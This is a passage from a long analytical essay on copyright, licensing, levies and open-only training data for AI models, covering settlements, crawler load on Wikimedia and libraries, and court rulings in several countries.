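| Learnright | Negotiation, after a change in the law | None yet | No, if open licences cover the new right |
| Levy on copying for training | A rate set by law | The illustrator's $100, if the pool were compulsory | No |
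| Levy on AI revenue | A rate set by law | 1% of Meta's forecast revenue, or $4.6–14 billion over ten years | Yes |

**Paid licences.** Licensing satisfies premise 1 when the seller is the creator or represents her, and it's the only arrangement in the table that already gives creators both a choice and a fee. It works best for people who own many works or famous ones. Meta's negotiations show why others have trouble selling licences. Individual authors generally held the right to license their books for AI training, and no organisation could negotiate for all of them. Where publishers did hold the right, it covered only some regions.

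The likely sums are also small. If Meta had divided $100 million equally among the 196,640 books in Books3, each would have earned about $509. If it had divided the same amount among five million books, each would have earned $20. An illustrator with 500 pictures in a training set of 500 million has almost no bargaining power on her own, because a developer that removed them would lose one picture in a million.

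The two sides in the OpenAI case disagree about whether a real market for training licences exists. The Copyright Alliance (2026) describes the markets as robust. Sag replies that many of the deals are for access to content or an end to litigation, which doesn't establish a wider market for training, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. Both may be right about different material, since a few hundred publishers can sign contracts but nobody can negotiate with every person who has posted online.

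The largest known payment to authors came from Anthropic's settlement of the Bartz lawsuit over pirated books. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025) put the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval on July 20, 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

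Rights holders claimed 440,490 of the books in the Anthropic settlement, or 91.3%, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), although fewer than 10% of eligible people take part in a typical class action. The whole fund goes to claimants after fees and expenses, so each unclaimed book raises the payment for the others. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) reports that the lawyers received about $101.5 million. The rest comes to just under $3,200 per claimed book, before other expenses. The payments go to authors or publishers (Fortune, 2026), so a novelist may not receive the whole sum for her book.

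The high rate of claims shows that rights holders will come forward when the money is worth the trouble and someone has a list of their works. Published books have identifying numbers and registration records, which made a list possible, but most drawings and blog posts have neither.

Anthropic's settlement concerned piracy, so it is a poor guide to what training is worth. It also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, according to the Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers.

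The learnright, as described in the article that proposed it, would legally require developers to get a creator's permission to train on a work. Unlike the Bartz settlement, this would protect creators whose work a company had obtained lawfully. But creators would be paid only if developers wanted their works enough to pay for them, and others could use open material instead. A strong learnright might therefore lead to more open-only training and less payment than its supporters expect. An artist who wants a share of the companies' income would gain little unless she could bargain together with many others.

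**Levies.** Governments have often used levies where people copy on a large scale and nobody can get permission for every copy. Germany has charged one on recording equipment since the 1960s because home taping was impossible to police, and collecting societies distribute the money to musicians and authors. Developers could pay a similar charge for each work they train on. Creators would receive something without having to find the developers or sue them, but they would lose the power to refuse. For someone who objects to training, a levy therefore does not remove the wrong in premise 1.

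A levy on revenue works differently because it doesn't depend on whose work the developer used. Chhabria's order cites Meta's estimate that it would earn between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion from generative AI over ten years. A 1% levy would raise between $4.6 billion and $14 billion over the decade, or between $460 and $1,400 a year for each of a million creators. The rate and the number of creators are invented, and Meta's forecast may be optimistic, but these payments are closer to the illustrator's $4,000 loss than $100 is. Levies on other AI companies would add to them.

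Such a levy could be combined with open-only training, which would address consent while the levy replaced some of the lost income. An open-only developer has taken nothing from the illustrator, so she can't claim the money as payment for her pictures. The levy would instead have to rest on Goetze's argument from Rawls, or on society's wish for people to go on making art. On either ground, it's hard to see why illustrators should get the money and translators or call-centre workers who lose their jobs to AI should not.

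Any levy also needs a rule for dividing the money. Equal payments per work would reward people who post a great many pictures, including generated ones. Payments based on each work's influence on the output would be fairer, but Sag cites an August 2026 *Nature Communications* paper by Zheng Dai and David Gifford on how often an image generator's output can't be traced to particular training pictures. Payments based on sales would favour artists who are already successful. Britain's Public Lending Right, under which the government pays authors when libraries lend their books, addresses that last problem by capping payments at £6,600 a year per author. But libraries can count loans, and nobody has an equally simple way to count the commissions an illustrator didn't get.

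## Effects on smaller developers and on the people who share openly

Premise 5 is that open-only training leaves no comparable wrong to creators in place, but such training affects more people than the illustrators who lose commissions. Start-ups, universities and volunteer groups that build models would have less material to work with, while richer companies might buy what they lacked. People who write Wikipedia articles or put museum collections online would supply much of the remaining material. They are creators too, so if developers treat them badly, open-only training moves a wrong from one group of creators to another.

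### The entrenchment objection

In *Why datasets built on public domain might not be enough for AI*, the Open Source Initiative worries about the effect on smaller developers if lawmakers come to treat collections such as Common Corpus as the only legitimate source of training data. The organisation, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, still calls Common Corpus a useful achievement because researchers can train on it without an immediate risk of lawsuits.

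Large technology companies have gathered data for decades, can sign private licensing deals, and can afford to go to court instead of paying. University groups and start-ups can do little of this. If developers may use only public-domain text and whatever they can buy, small developers are left with the public-domain text, while large ones can also buy data. The organisation asks who would benefit from certificates like Fairly Trained's. It also expects large copyright owners to exploit any consensus that creators need protection by lobbying for longer and broader copyright, which legislatures rarely cut back.

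This objection applies less to open-only training than to a looser rule under which developers need permission but may pay for it. If every developer used only open material, large companies couldn't train on their licensed archives either, and start-ups would have the same texts. Rich companies gain under the looser rule. However, premise 1 gives no reason to object to paid licences, so the argument for open-only training seems to lead to the looser rule. Keeping the competition level would mean forbidding authors to sell training licences, which would override willing sellers for the benefit of smaller AI companies.

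Even a ban on paid licences wouldn't give everyone the same start. Companies that had trained on the whole web before the ban would still have those models, while a newcomer would begin with something like the Comma models.

Licences are a real obstacle for small teams. The Tamil model Agaram cost about $13,900 to build, enough to pay for four books at the Bartz settlement's rate of about $3,000 each. An ordinary training licence would probably cost far less, but the team would still have to find each owner and agree terms. For the largest models, though, computing is also a barrier, and a start-up that can't afford to train on 10 trillion tokens gains little from permission to do so. The objection to requiring licences is therefore strongest for developers in the middle, such as universities and national laboratories that could train a good model but couldn't license a library.

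### Freedom to learn

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, bases its case for start-ups on the rights of readers. Matt Perault (2026) argues in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, published on the firm's website, that anyone who can lawfully open a page may read it, analyse it and build on it, and should keep that freedom when they use a machine to do the learning.

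His main precedent is the search engine. Its developers copy web pages and analyse the copies, and they could never have negotiated with every site. He also cites an early twentieth-century US Supreme Court ruling against a publisher that had printed a notice in a book forbidding anyone to sell it for less than a dollar. He argues that site owners likewise shouldn't be able to forbid in their terms of service what copyright law allows. He accepts that developers must not get round a paywall and that users must not generate copies of protected articles. Otherwise, he wants site owners to rely mainly on voluntary signals like robots.txt, because start-ups can't afford custom licences and have no large private stores of data.

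Perault has a stronger argument than people who compare a model with a reader, because he attributes the freedom to the person who uses the machine. But his proposals concern what the law should allow, so they don't settle premise 1. Search engines are also a doubtful precedent, because they send visitors to the sites they copy and chatbots often don't.

Andreessen Horowitz's funds stand to gain if training data stays free. This doesn't refute Perault, but it is a reason to ask whether the start-ups he has in mind are the developers who most need free data, since a company with venture capital can buy more licences than a university laboratory.

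### Authors as suppliers

The copyright blog Copyhype (2025) replied to Michael Carrier and Derek Slater, who had defended limits on copyright as a way to prevent an AI monopoly. Copyhype argued that AI companies pay for engineers, chips and electricity, and that people ask only authors to go unpaid so that more companies can compete. It also blamed AI companies for the lack of a licensing market, since most of them copied first and did nothing to help build one.

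The reply adds that free data wouldn't help newcomers much, because collecting and cleaning data is expensive. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars buying and scanning books, and it kept the collection's existence secret. The reply also quotes the law professor Jonathan Barnett, who argues that weak copyright favours large companies. He reasons that if nobody can sell data, only companies that can fund it from another business will produce it.

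Unlike a chip or a unit of electricity, an essay is still available after any number of developers have trained on it. Licensing is harder than buying chips because a developer can buy thousands of chips from one seller but may need essays from millions. That doesn't explain why authors should bear the burden. A government that wanted start-ups to have cheap electricity would subsidise it rather than let them take it from their neighbours. Concern for small developers is a good reason to help them, but a poor reason to use an illustrator's work against her wishes.

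Shared open collections can help smaller developers. Baack and colleagues hope that developers will use them as a common base, so that a few large companies don't control research on language models. Anyone can download the Common Pile and start training, as the makers of TinyComma did, without repeating its compilers' work. Open collections also reduce the risk of lawsuits, which worries small developers most. Many volunteer projects have no legal entity to answer a claim, so Baack and colleagues suggest a "safe harbor", a grace period in which compilers could correct a licensing mistake before facing legal consequences.

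Sharing helps small developers but does not close the gap with large companies, which can add the same collections to their other data. The Open Source Initiative predicted that public-domain collections would never match private ones in size. Common Corpus has since added openly licensed text and grown to about 2.27 trillion tokens, according to Walled Culture's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global* (2026). That is still less than a quarter of the 10 trillion or more that the largest developers report.

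### The load on Wikimedia, libraries and archives

AI crawlers have raised costs for the people who pay to keep open collections online. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, also runs Wikimedia Commons, which holds 144 million pictures, videos and other files. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported that the bandwidth used for multimedia downloads had grown 50% since January 2024. They attributed this largely to programs that collect images for AI models.

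Bots cost Wikimedia more per page than people do. The foundation keeps copies of popular pages in data centres around the world, so a reader's request usually travels only to the nearest one. A page that hardly anyone reads has to come from a main data centre, which costs more. Crawlers request more of these pages because they work through everything, while people tend to read the same popular pages. Bots therefore accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. On those figures, a bot's request was roughly three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) cites an experiment in which the share of requests that the stored copies couldn't answer doubled when AI programs made up a quarter of the traffic.

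The extra traffic also leaves less room for surges. After Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's connections were full, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller and her colleagues wrote that their systems should have handled this easily.

In *New global API rate limits*, Jonathan Tweed (2026) wrote for the Wikimedia Foundation that automated requests were still causing "unsustainable load", and announced limits on how fast programs could query its systems. About a third of those requests came from programs that didn't identify themselves. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026) lists a 50% cut in the time engineers spend fighting scrapers among the foundation's aims. In October, the foundation announced that OpenAI's agents had made millions of automated requests,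 which may have contributed to a partial outage in May (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). Those agents were carrying out tasks rather than collecting training data, so a rule about training wouldn't have prevented the requests.

Libraries and museums often have fewer resources to cope with such traffic. Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, surveyed 43 institutions and hosting services with online collections. Traffic had recently risen at 39 of them, of which 27 blamed bots that collect AI training data and seven more thought bots might be contributing. Many hadn't noticed the growth until it knocked their collections offline. Weinberg warns that institutions with problems were more likely to reply, so the proportions probably overstate how common the trouble is. Shearer and Walk (2025), in *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories*, surveyed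 sites that store research papers. More than 90% of the 66 that replied had had trouble with aggressive bots, often several times a week, according to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory.

An open licence lets people use a work, but it doesn't oblige a library to serve a million requests a day. In *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, Petrillo and Müller sum up the Wikimedia Foundation's position as "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not". They complain that some crawlers ignore robots.txt and evade rate limits, and that several teams at one company may each download the same data.

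Open-only training could make this worse. Weinberg noticed that bots seemed to behave the same whether or not a collection had legal restrictions. But if every developer trained only on open material, they would all want the same few sources, with Wikimedia and the libraries among the most sought after.

Shared copies would avoid much of this traffic, because a developer that downloads the Common Pile doesn't need to crawl the sites it came from. Wikimedia has long offered Wikipedia's text as bulk files for this reason. But a long-standing contributor commented on Mueller's article that Wikimedia had offered no such files for Commons images for over a decade, so people who wanted the whole collection couldn't get it without burdening the site. Mueller agreed that bulk files might help volunteers and researchers, but replied that companies also scrape text they could download in bulk. She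 thought they preferred one tool that works on every site. A developer that trains on open material can avoid most of the harm by using bulk copies where they exist and crawling slowly where they don't.

### Sites that have closed to crawlers

Many site owners have responded to AI companies by blocking their crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study by Shayne Longpre, Robert Mahari and colleagues, examined C4, a widely used collection of web text. In a single year, site owners had put more than 5% of its text fully off limits, including more than 28% of the text from its most actively maintained and important sources. The blogging platform Medium announced in 2023 that it would block AI crawlers, saying that AI companies had "leached value from writers in order to spam internet readers" (*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, 2025).

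Blocking also affects people who have nothing to do with AI. The international repository association COAR (2025) reports that some research repositories now refuse all automated visitors, including the indexes that help scholars find papers. Journalists, security researchers and the Internet Archive rely on crawling too, as Tori Noble pointed out on Techdirt in June 2026. Baack and colleagues trace part of the problem to robots.txt, which lets site owners choose which crawlers to admit but not what those crawlers may do with the pages. Many owners who object to commercial chatbots therefore block Common Crawl, which researchers and nonprofits also use.

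The file constrains only those who obey it, so a researcher who does may lose access while a company that ignores it keeps crawling. AI search crawlers rarely check the file, according to research cited in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*. Institutions that want to block crawlers reliably could require a login, but those in Weinberg's survey were reluctant to, partly because they had put their collections online for anyone to see.

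If most developers trained only on public-domain and openly licensed data, bloggers and newspapers would have less reason to block AI crawlers, since developers wouldn't want those sites' pages. This would benefit people who read or study the web. But libraries and encyclopedias would still have to deal with crawler traffic.

### Whether licensed use can be exploitation

Wikipedia's volunteer editors let anyone, including some of the world's richest companies, reuse their work. Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, call AI companies' use of it "legally fine, but not ethically". They argue that volunteers pooled their work on the understanding that nobody could close it off, and that AI companies turn it into closed models and return nothing. Readers' small donations pay for servers that those companies use heavily. Editors can't allow use for the public good while refusing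 corporate use, because the site's licence permits both. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) adds that today's image and text generators wouldn't exist without open collections and the people who curate and catalogue them.

Consent doesn't rule out exploitation. A driver who charges a stranded motorist $5,000 for a lift out of the desert takes unfair advantage of her need, even if she agrees. Wikipedia's editors weren't in need when they accepted the licence, though, and they chose to write for everyone. A billionaire who borrows a novel from a public library exploits nobody, but he would treat others unfairly if he sent a thousand assistants to the desk every morning, so that no one else could reach it, and left the town to pay for the extra staff.

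Profit alone therefore doesn't make the use of open work exploitative. The use becomes unfair when companies shift their costs onto volunteers and donors, or ignore the credit and openness that contributors were promised. Those are wrongs to creators, and open-only training doesn't remove them, so premise 5 is false unless developers also behave well towards the collections they use. Doing so costs little, and most developers could afford to pay for bandwidth and link to sources.

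Khattar and Kostakis would still object that volunteers supply the material and companies keep the profits. Open-source software has worked this way for decades, and many programmers accept it, but it can leave important projects dangerously underfunded. They cite OpenSSL, software that protects much of the internet's traffic. When a serious flaw was discovered in 2014, the project depended on about $2,000 a year in donations. Companies that rely on open work have a practical reason to support it, even if they owe its makers nothing.

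In January 2026, on Wikipedia's 25th anniversary, the Wikimedia Foundation announced paid arrangements with five technology companies (*Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity*). The companies get data faster and in larger volumes through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. Nobody disclosed the sums. Khattar and Kostakis worry that if the foundation relies on a few such customers, it will start to defer to them. They recommend capping any one company's share of the budget, spending some of the money on Wikipedias in poorly funded languages, and charging heavy AI users a "commons levy".

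Wikimedia can't charge much for access, however, because the text is under CC BY-SA and a company that dislikes the price can get it from someone else's copy. In practice the foundation is selling speed and reliability. Only a law could impose a levy that companies couldn't avoid.

### Whether people will go on sharing

Open collections grow only if people keep adding to them. Holguin (2025) reported in *Wikimedia urges AI firms to stop scraping its content* that Wikimedia's human page views fell by 8% in a year. In a draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation says that nearly 90% of visitors used to arrive through Google, and that this traffic is in lasting decline as people read AI summaries instead. It expects the loss of visibility to reduce its income and editors' motivation.

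According to the plan's estimates, Wikipedia has about 1.5 billion monthly readers, 7.7 million donors and 273,000 editors. If the number of editors fell by 8%, as page views did, Wikipedia would lose about 22,000 of them. That figure is probably too pessimistic, because the readers who leave first are likely to be those who wanted a single fact, and few of them would have edited.

Stack Overflow has suffered a larger loss. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 2024) estimated that activity there fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to the chatbot and to mathematics forums, where it was less useful at the time. Programmers mostly seem to have left because they could get answers elsewhere, not because they resented AI companies.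 On Freesound, where uploaders had reason to be resentful, many switched to a licence that requires credit and kept sharing.

There is better evidence that chatbots draw people away from the sites where they would have contributed, and this doesn't depend on what the chatbots were trained on. A model trained only on open material can answer a question about the French Revolution using what it learned from Wikipedia, so its user has no need to visit the site. If Wikipedia declined, the model's developer would suffer too, because it couldn't turn to newspapers or recent books for new facts. Links to sources would help, and the Wikimedia Foundation is developing rules for how companies should credit its content and trying to measure how many visitors they send back.

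### Proposed remedies

Creative Commons designed CC signals so that people who hold collections can ask for something in return for AI use, instead of only allowing or refusing it. The first draft, from June 2025, offered four requests. A museum could ask developers to credit it, support it with money or in kind, contribute to the wider commons, or make the resulting AI system open.

The signals are mostly voluntary, and a company that ignores robots.txt will presumably ignore them too. They could still help developers who want to behave well, and might lead some owners to admit crawlers they now block. Perault also favours voluntary signals, but warns that platforms shouldn't set them for their users. Museums and websites raise the same problem, since they may not want what the people who made their contents want.

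Developers can also give back without a signal. The Common Pile team sent YouTube channels transcripts of the videos it had used and offered Common Crawl its work on finding openly licensed pages, according to Baack and colleagues.

**A books data commons.** The Open Source Initiative would rather policymakers support something like the proposal in *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (2024), by Open Future and Creative Commons. Many developers would share one collection of digitised books, so they wouldn't each have to scan their own as Anthropic did. The paper considered including both public-domain books and copyrighted books that legal exceptions might allow. Someone who accepts premise 1 could support the public-domain part but would want authors' permission for the rest. The Open Source Initiative has less reason to insist on permission because its main concern is competition.

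Governments could pay libraries to scan public-domain books that exist only on paper. Roughly 480,000 American books probably lost their copyright because it was not renewed. At 100,000 tokens a book, they would contain about 48 billion tokens, about a tenth as many as the cleaned Common Pile. Scanning them all at a hypothetical price of $30 a book would cost about $14 million, or 1% of Anthropic's settlement with authors. Someone would first have to identify the titles, and libraries have already scanned some of them.

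Even after a work is scanned, contracts often limit what people may do with the files. Baack and colleagues want libraries to stop adding restrictions to public-domain works, and suggest that public libraries or the EU certify which works qualify. They also ask how to encourage cultural institutions to share their holdings with everyone instead of signing exclusive deals with large technology companies. A government that pays for the scanning could make free bulk downloads a condition of the grant, which would also keep crawlers off the library's website.

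People who disagree about copyright often agree that governments should support open training data. Walled Culture, which praises open licensing, calls for more governments to follow France, whose culture ministry supported Common Corpus. Perault proposes a public "Open Data Commons" and complains that data from American agencies such as NASA is often behind paywalls or in awkward formats. Public collections would help small developers most, since large ones can already pay for scanning. But a model won't learn how people write today from old books and government data, so governments would also have to pay living writers to release new work under open licences.

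## Courts, governments and interest groups

Governments can pay for open training data, but their copyright laws probably have more effect on whether developers use it. The benefit of training only on open material depends on what else the law lets developers use.

### Three kinds of rule

Some legal rules let developers train on any work they can lawfully access. Others let them train on a work unless the rights holder opts out, or only if the rights holder opts in. The table shows what a company could train on under each kind of rule without contacting anyone first.

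| Work | Unlicensed training lawful | Opt-out | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel in the public domain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wikipedia article (CC BY-SA) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the licence's conditions |
| Blog with no licence notice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blog whose owner has objected to AI training | Yes | No | No |

A company that uses only open material can train on the novel and the Wikipedia article under any of these rules. It can therefore sell one model in many countries, as long as it accounts for their different copyright terms.

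Where unlicensed training is lawful, a company that trains only on public-domain and openly licensed data does more than the law requires. It gives up blogs that its competitors use, and the only legal benefit is some protection if the law changes. That protection has some value, because a company that trained on the blogs can't remove them from a finished model if a court later rules against it.

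Under an opt-out rule, a developer has to look for owners' objections, which may be in robots.txt, a site's terms or the file itself. It also has to record when it looked, since an owner may object later. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) prefers this rule to one that requires a licence for every item, but thinks it will work only if owners can state their objections in a standard machine-readable form. Training only on public-domain and openly licensed data avoids most of this work. If a site carries an open licence but also blocks AI crawlers, the developer can rely on the licence instead of the legal exception, but then has to meet the licence's conditions.

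Under an opt-in rule, using open material is the cheapest way to comply. If finding and signing up a blog's owner cost $20 in staff time, a million blogs would cost $20 million before any owner received a fee. Wikipedia's editors have already given permission through an open licence. The licence's conditions would matter more than they do now in the United States, because a developer could no longer argue that fair use made the licence unnecessary.

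Biga argues that no rule can give AI companies and rights holders everything they want, so governments have to decide how much economic growth they would give up to strengthen creators' position. He points out that copyright still applies to what a model produces, even where training is free. That protects a novelist from a chatbot that reprints her book, but it does nothing for one who objects to the training itself. He also warns that countries with strict rules will make it too risky to digitise their own archives and end up without models that reflect their culture. This is a fair worry about twentieth-century archives, but it has little force for older ones, which anyone may scan under any of the three rules.

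### The United States

American law doesn't yet fit any column of the table, because fair use depends on the facts of each case. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, a summary by the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, was updated on November 17, 2026, and cites a count of more than 150 lawsuits by copyright owners against AI companies. The trial judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both excused the training but disagreed about market harm. The appeals court that ruled against ROSS stressed that the company's tool was not generative, so the service thinks the decision may matter little for chatbots.

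The Trump administration has taken the developers' side. In March 2026 the White House said in a policy framework that training on copyrighted material doesn't break the law, but that the courts should settle the question. On September 1 the Justice Department went further by filing a statement of interest in the OpenAI case in New York, asking Judge Stein to reject any argument that training language models on copyrighted text is illegal. Such statements let the government advise a court in a case to which it isn't a party.

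The law professor Matthew Sag, who agrees with most of what the department told the court, summarises its reasoning in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026). The department argued that developers copy articles to learn statistical patterns in language, which is a different purpose from informing or entertaining readers, as the articles do. On this view, a court should consider training separately from any infringing text that a model later produces. The department also rejected Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution, arguing that copyright doesn't protect authors from competition as such.

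The department argued on policy grounds that a duty to buy licences would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). That is plausible if developers in other countries can train for free. It gives a government a reason to allow unlicensed training, but it has no bearing on whether the training wrongs authors. The department did expect a market to survive for "specialized access to real-time, pay-walled, proprietary" content, so publishers could still charge for access to today's news even if they had no say over its use in training.

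The Justice Department's statement surprised important agencies, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026) in *Scoop*. It also doesn't represent the whole government's view. The Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, concluded in May 2025 that some training will be fair use and some won't, and it accepts that market dilution can count against a developer. Techdirt, which has campaigned for strong fair use for decades, endorses the statement's argument in *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026) but says that this Justice Department has no credibility.

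Stein can ignore the statement, and the publishers have asked him to give it no weight. OpenAI, Microsoft and the New York Times have each asked him to decide fair use in their favour before trial, according to *AI Copyright Is Three Problems and Your Contract Covers One* (Brinsa, 2026).

Congress is considering several bills but has passed none. The Congressional Research Service lists three proposals that would make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material, which would bring American law closest to an opt-in rule. One of them, a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, conflicts with the administration's position. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether a developer had used their work. The CLEAR Act would require developers to file a notice about the registered works in their datasets. Developers that used only open material would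 have little to file, since few people register Wikipedia articles or forum posts.

The service also suggests that Congress might wait for more rulings. That wouldn't change much for open-only developers. They don't need to win the fair-use argument, but they also have no advantage over competitors who may turn out to have acted lawfully.

### The European Union and Germany

The EU's 2019 text-and-data-mining exception lets rightsholders opt out of commercial use, but lawyers have disputed whether it covers generative AI at all. The EU's highest court received its first case on generative AI from Hungary. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google and alleged that the models behind the Gemini chatbot had been trained on its articles and that the chatbot had reproduced them for users between June 2023 and May 2024.

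Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose job is to propose a solution to the court, gave his advice on November 3, 2026. He told the judges not to answer the questions about training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's Spanish press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and he didn't consider training an "online use" of a newspaper, which the publishers' special right covers. In case the judges wanted it, he still gave his view that the exception generally lets developers train on protected works without permission.

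The opinion gave developers the outcome they wanted on training, but Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reported it as a defeat, with a headline about the chatbot's answers. Gemini looks up news articles while it composes a reply, and Szpunar thinks this can infringe a publisher's right. He would have a court ask whether the chatbot got round a barrier such as a paywall, and whether the answer only reports facts or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Google would be responsible if such copying was part of its business model, or if it had done too little to prevent it.

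Training only on open data doesn't help with that problem. A company could train a model on public-domain books and Wikipedia alone, then connect it to a search engine that fetches current news articles. Under Szpunar's test, the model's answers could infringe just as Gemini's might. A publisher losing readers to AI summaries therefore has more to gain from a rule about retrieval than from one about training data.

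The court has not yet ruled and need not follow the advocate general's advice. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) wrote that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional, and that intellectual property law can deal with only a small fraction of AI's consequences.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, doubts the opinion's economics. He counts 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, but he says no competition authority has found that they can. Weak bargaining power is also a problem for opt-out rules in general. A small news site that depends on Google for its readers may be afraid to refuse Google anything, so its failure to object is poor evidence that it agrees.

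German courts have applied the exception. Hollich lists a ruling against the photographer Robert Kneschke, who had sued LAION, a nonprofit that compiles lists of captioned pictures on the web. The exception lets nonprofit research bodies scrape works to build training datasets. Companies can also benefit from these datasets. For example, Stable Diffusion's makers trained it on pictures from LAION's lists.

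GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, did better against OpenAI. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, both by storing them in the model and by reproducing them in answers. ChatGPT would repeat the lyrics almost word for word in response to simple prompts. The mining exception didn't protect OpenAI, because it covers copying for analysis, and a model that has memorised a song has kept a copy of the song.

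Training on open material would have kept OpenAI out of this dispute, provided nobody had posted the lyrics under a false licence. But the ruling could also cause problems for developers who use only open material. If a model that has memorised a text contains a copy of it, a developer that releases the model is sharing the text. Wikipedia's attribution and share-alike conditions might then apply to any passages the model has memorised from it.

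### Britain

An English court came to a different answer on a similar question when Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, for training on Getty's photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that any had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability AI had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025 because the model doesn't store copies of the pictures.

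The English and German rulings may be compatible. The Munich court had seen ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics, while image generators only occasionally reproduce recognisable training pictures. A court could reasonably hold that some models contain copies of some works, and that a work's owner has to prove it in each case.

British law has an exception for computer analysis, but only for noncommercial research. A company that trains a commercial model in Britain generally needs permission, which looks like an opt-in rule. After the Getty ruling, though, the company can train its model in Virginia and offer it to customers in London. A strict rule about training gives developers little reason to use open material if they can avoid the rule by training in another country.

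In a consultation opened in late 2024, the British government proposed a copyright exception for commercial training, with an opt-out for rightsholders, as its preferred policy. Musicians and writers protested, and ministers later gave up that preference. The consultation also covered models trained abroad. In *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, Shemtov (2026) argues that Britain shouldn't apply its copyright rules to them. He says this would fit badly with international law, discourage investment and make it harder for people in Britain to use advanced AI. He criticises the EU's AI Act for a similar attempt to make foreign developers follow European copyright standards as a condition of selling in the EU.

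Shemtov may be right about international law, but under his policy British authors' right to refuse would mainly bind British companies. An illustrator in Leeds could stop a local start-up from training on her drawings, but not a firm in California.

### India

In July 2026 the Delhi High Court gave developers one of their clearest victories so far, although it is provisional. Justice Amit Bansal refused the news agency ANI's request for an interim injunction, which would have restrained OpenAI while ANI's lawsuit continued. He found that OpenAI's storage of ANI's articles did not amount to infringement (Prasad, 2026, *OpenAI's Act Of Storing ANI's Works Does Not Amount To Copyright Infringement*).

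Indian "fair dealing" is narrower than American fair use. It excuses copying only for purposes listed in the statute, one of which is private or personal use, including research. In *Has "private use" become an AI safe harbour?*, Verma considers the court's willingness to fit commercial training under that heading more important than its refusal of the injunction. The court's reading is surprising, since a product with millions of customers is hard to describe as a private use. ANI has appealed, arguing that the judge in effect applied American law. On September 15 the court asked OpenAI to reply, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

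The judge also reasoned that building language models would no longer be economically viable if developers needed licences from many different sources. Thyagarajan notes in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that this put the judge at odds with a government white paper, which had proposed a compulsory licence. Under that licence, developers could train on any work they could lawfully access but would have to pay royalties.

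The judge's reason is too strong as a general statement, because developers have built language models, such as the Comma models, without negotiating any licences. He has a better case for Indian languages, since open collections contain too little Hindi for a developer to build a good Hindi model from them alone today.

### How each side uses open-only models

Critics of scraping point to models trained only on public-domain and openly licensed data when a company says it has no choice but to scrape. OpenAI made the best-known such claim in 2024, when it said that training leading models without copyrighted work was impossible. The Copyright Office used the critics' point more carefully, arguing that voluntary licensing is sometimes feasible and observing that "some AI systems have now been trained exclusively on licensed or public domain works."

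That sentence combines two kinds of evidence. An image generator trained on a stock library that its maker had licensed shows that licensing can work, while a model trained on old books and government reports shows only that a developer can avoid licensing. Organisations that want AI companies to pay have reason to prefer the first example, because a publisher that tells a judge how well models do without its books will find it harder to ask a high price for them afterwards. The Copyright Alliance's chief executive stated its position in the title of an article, *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026).

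The weight of the necessity argument in court depends on what the copier was trying to make. The availability of open material counted heavily against ROSS, because free judicial opinions would have served it nearly as well. A company that wants to build a model like GPT-6 Astra can reply that nobody has done so from open material. In the Bartz case, Judge Alsup asked whether copying the books was reasonable for the purpose, not whether Anthropic could have made a weaker model without them.

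Developers and their supporters therefore stress the limits of open-only models and argue that paid licensing can't fill the gap. Sag accepts that paid licensing works for millions of rights, as it does for songs on the radio, but says that it won't scale to billions. The deals that make the news cover a tiny fraction of the text needed to train a leading model. This is a strong argument against paid licensing, but it doesn't apply to open licences, because nobody has to negotiate them. There isn't enough open material, though that might change if governments or companies paid for more of it.

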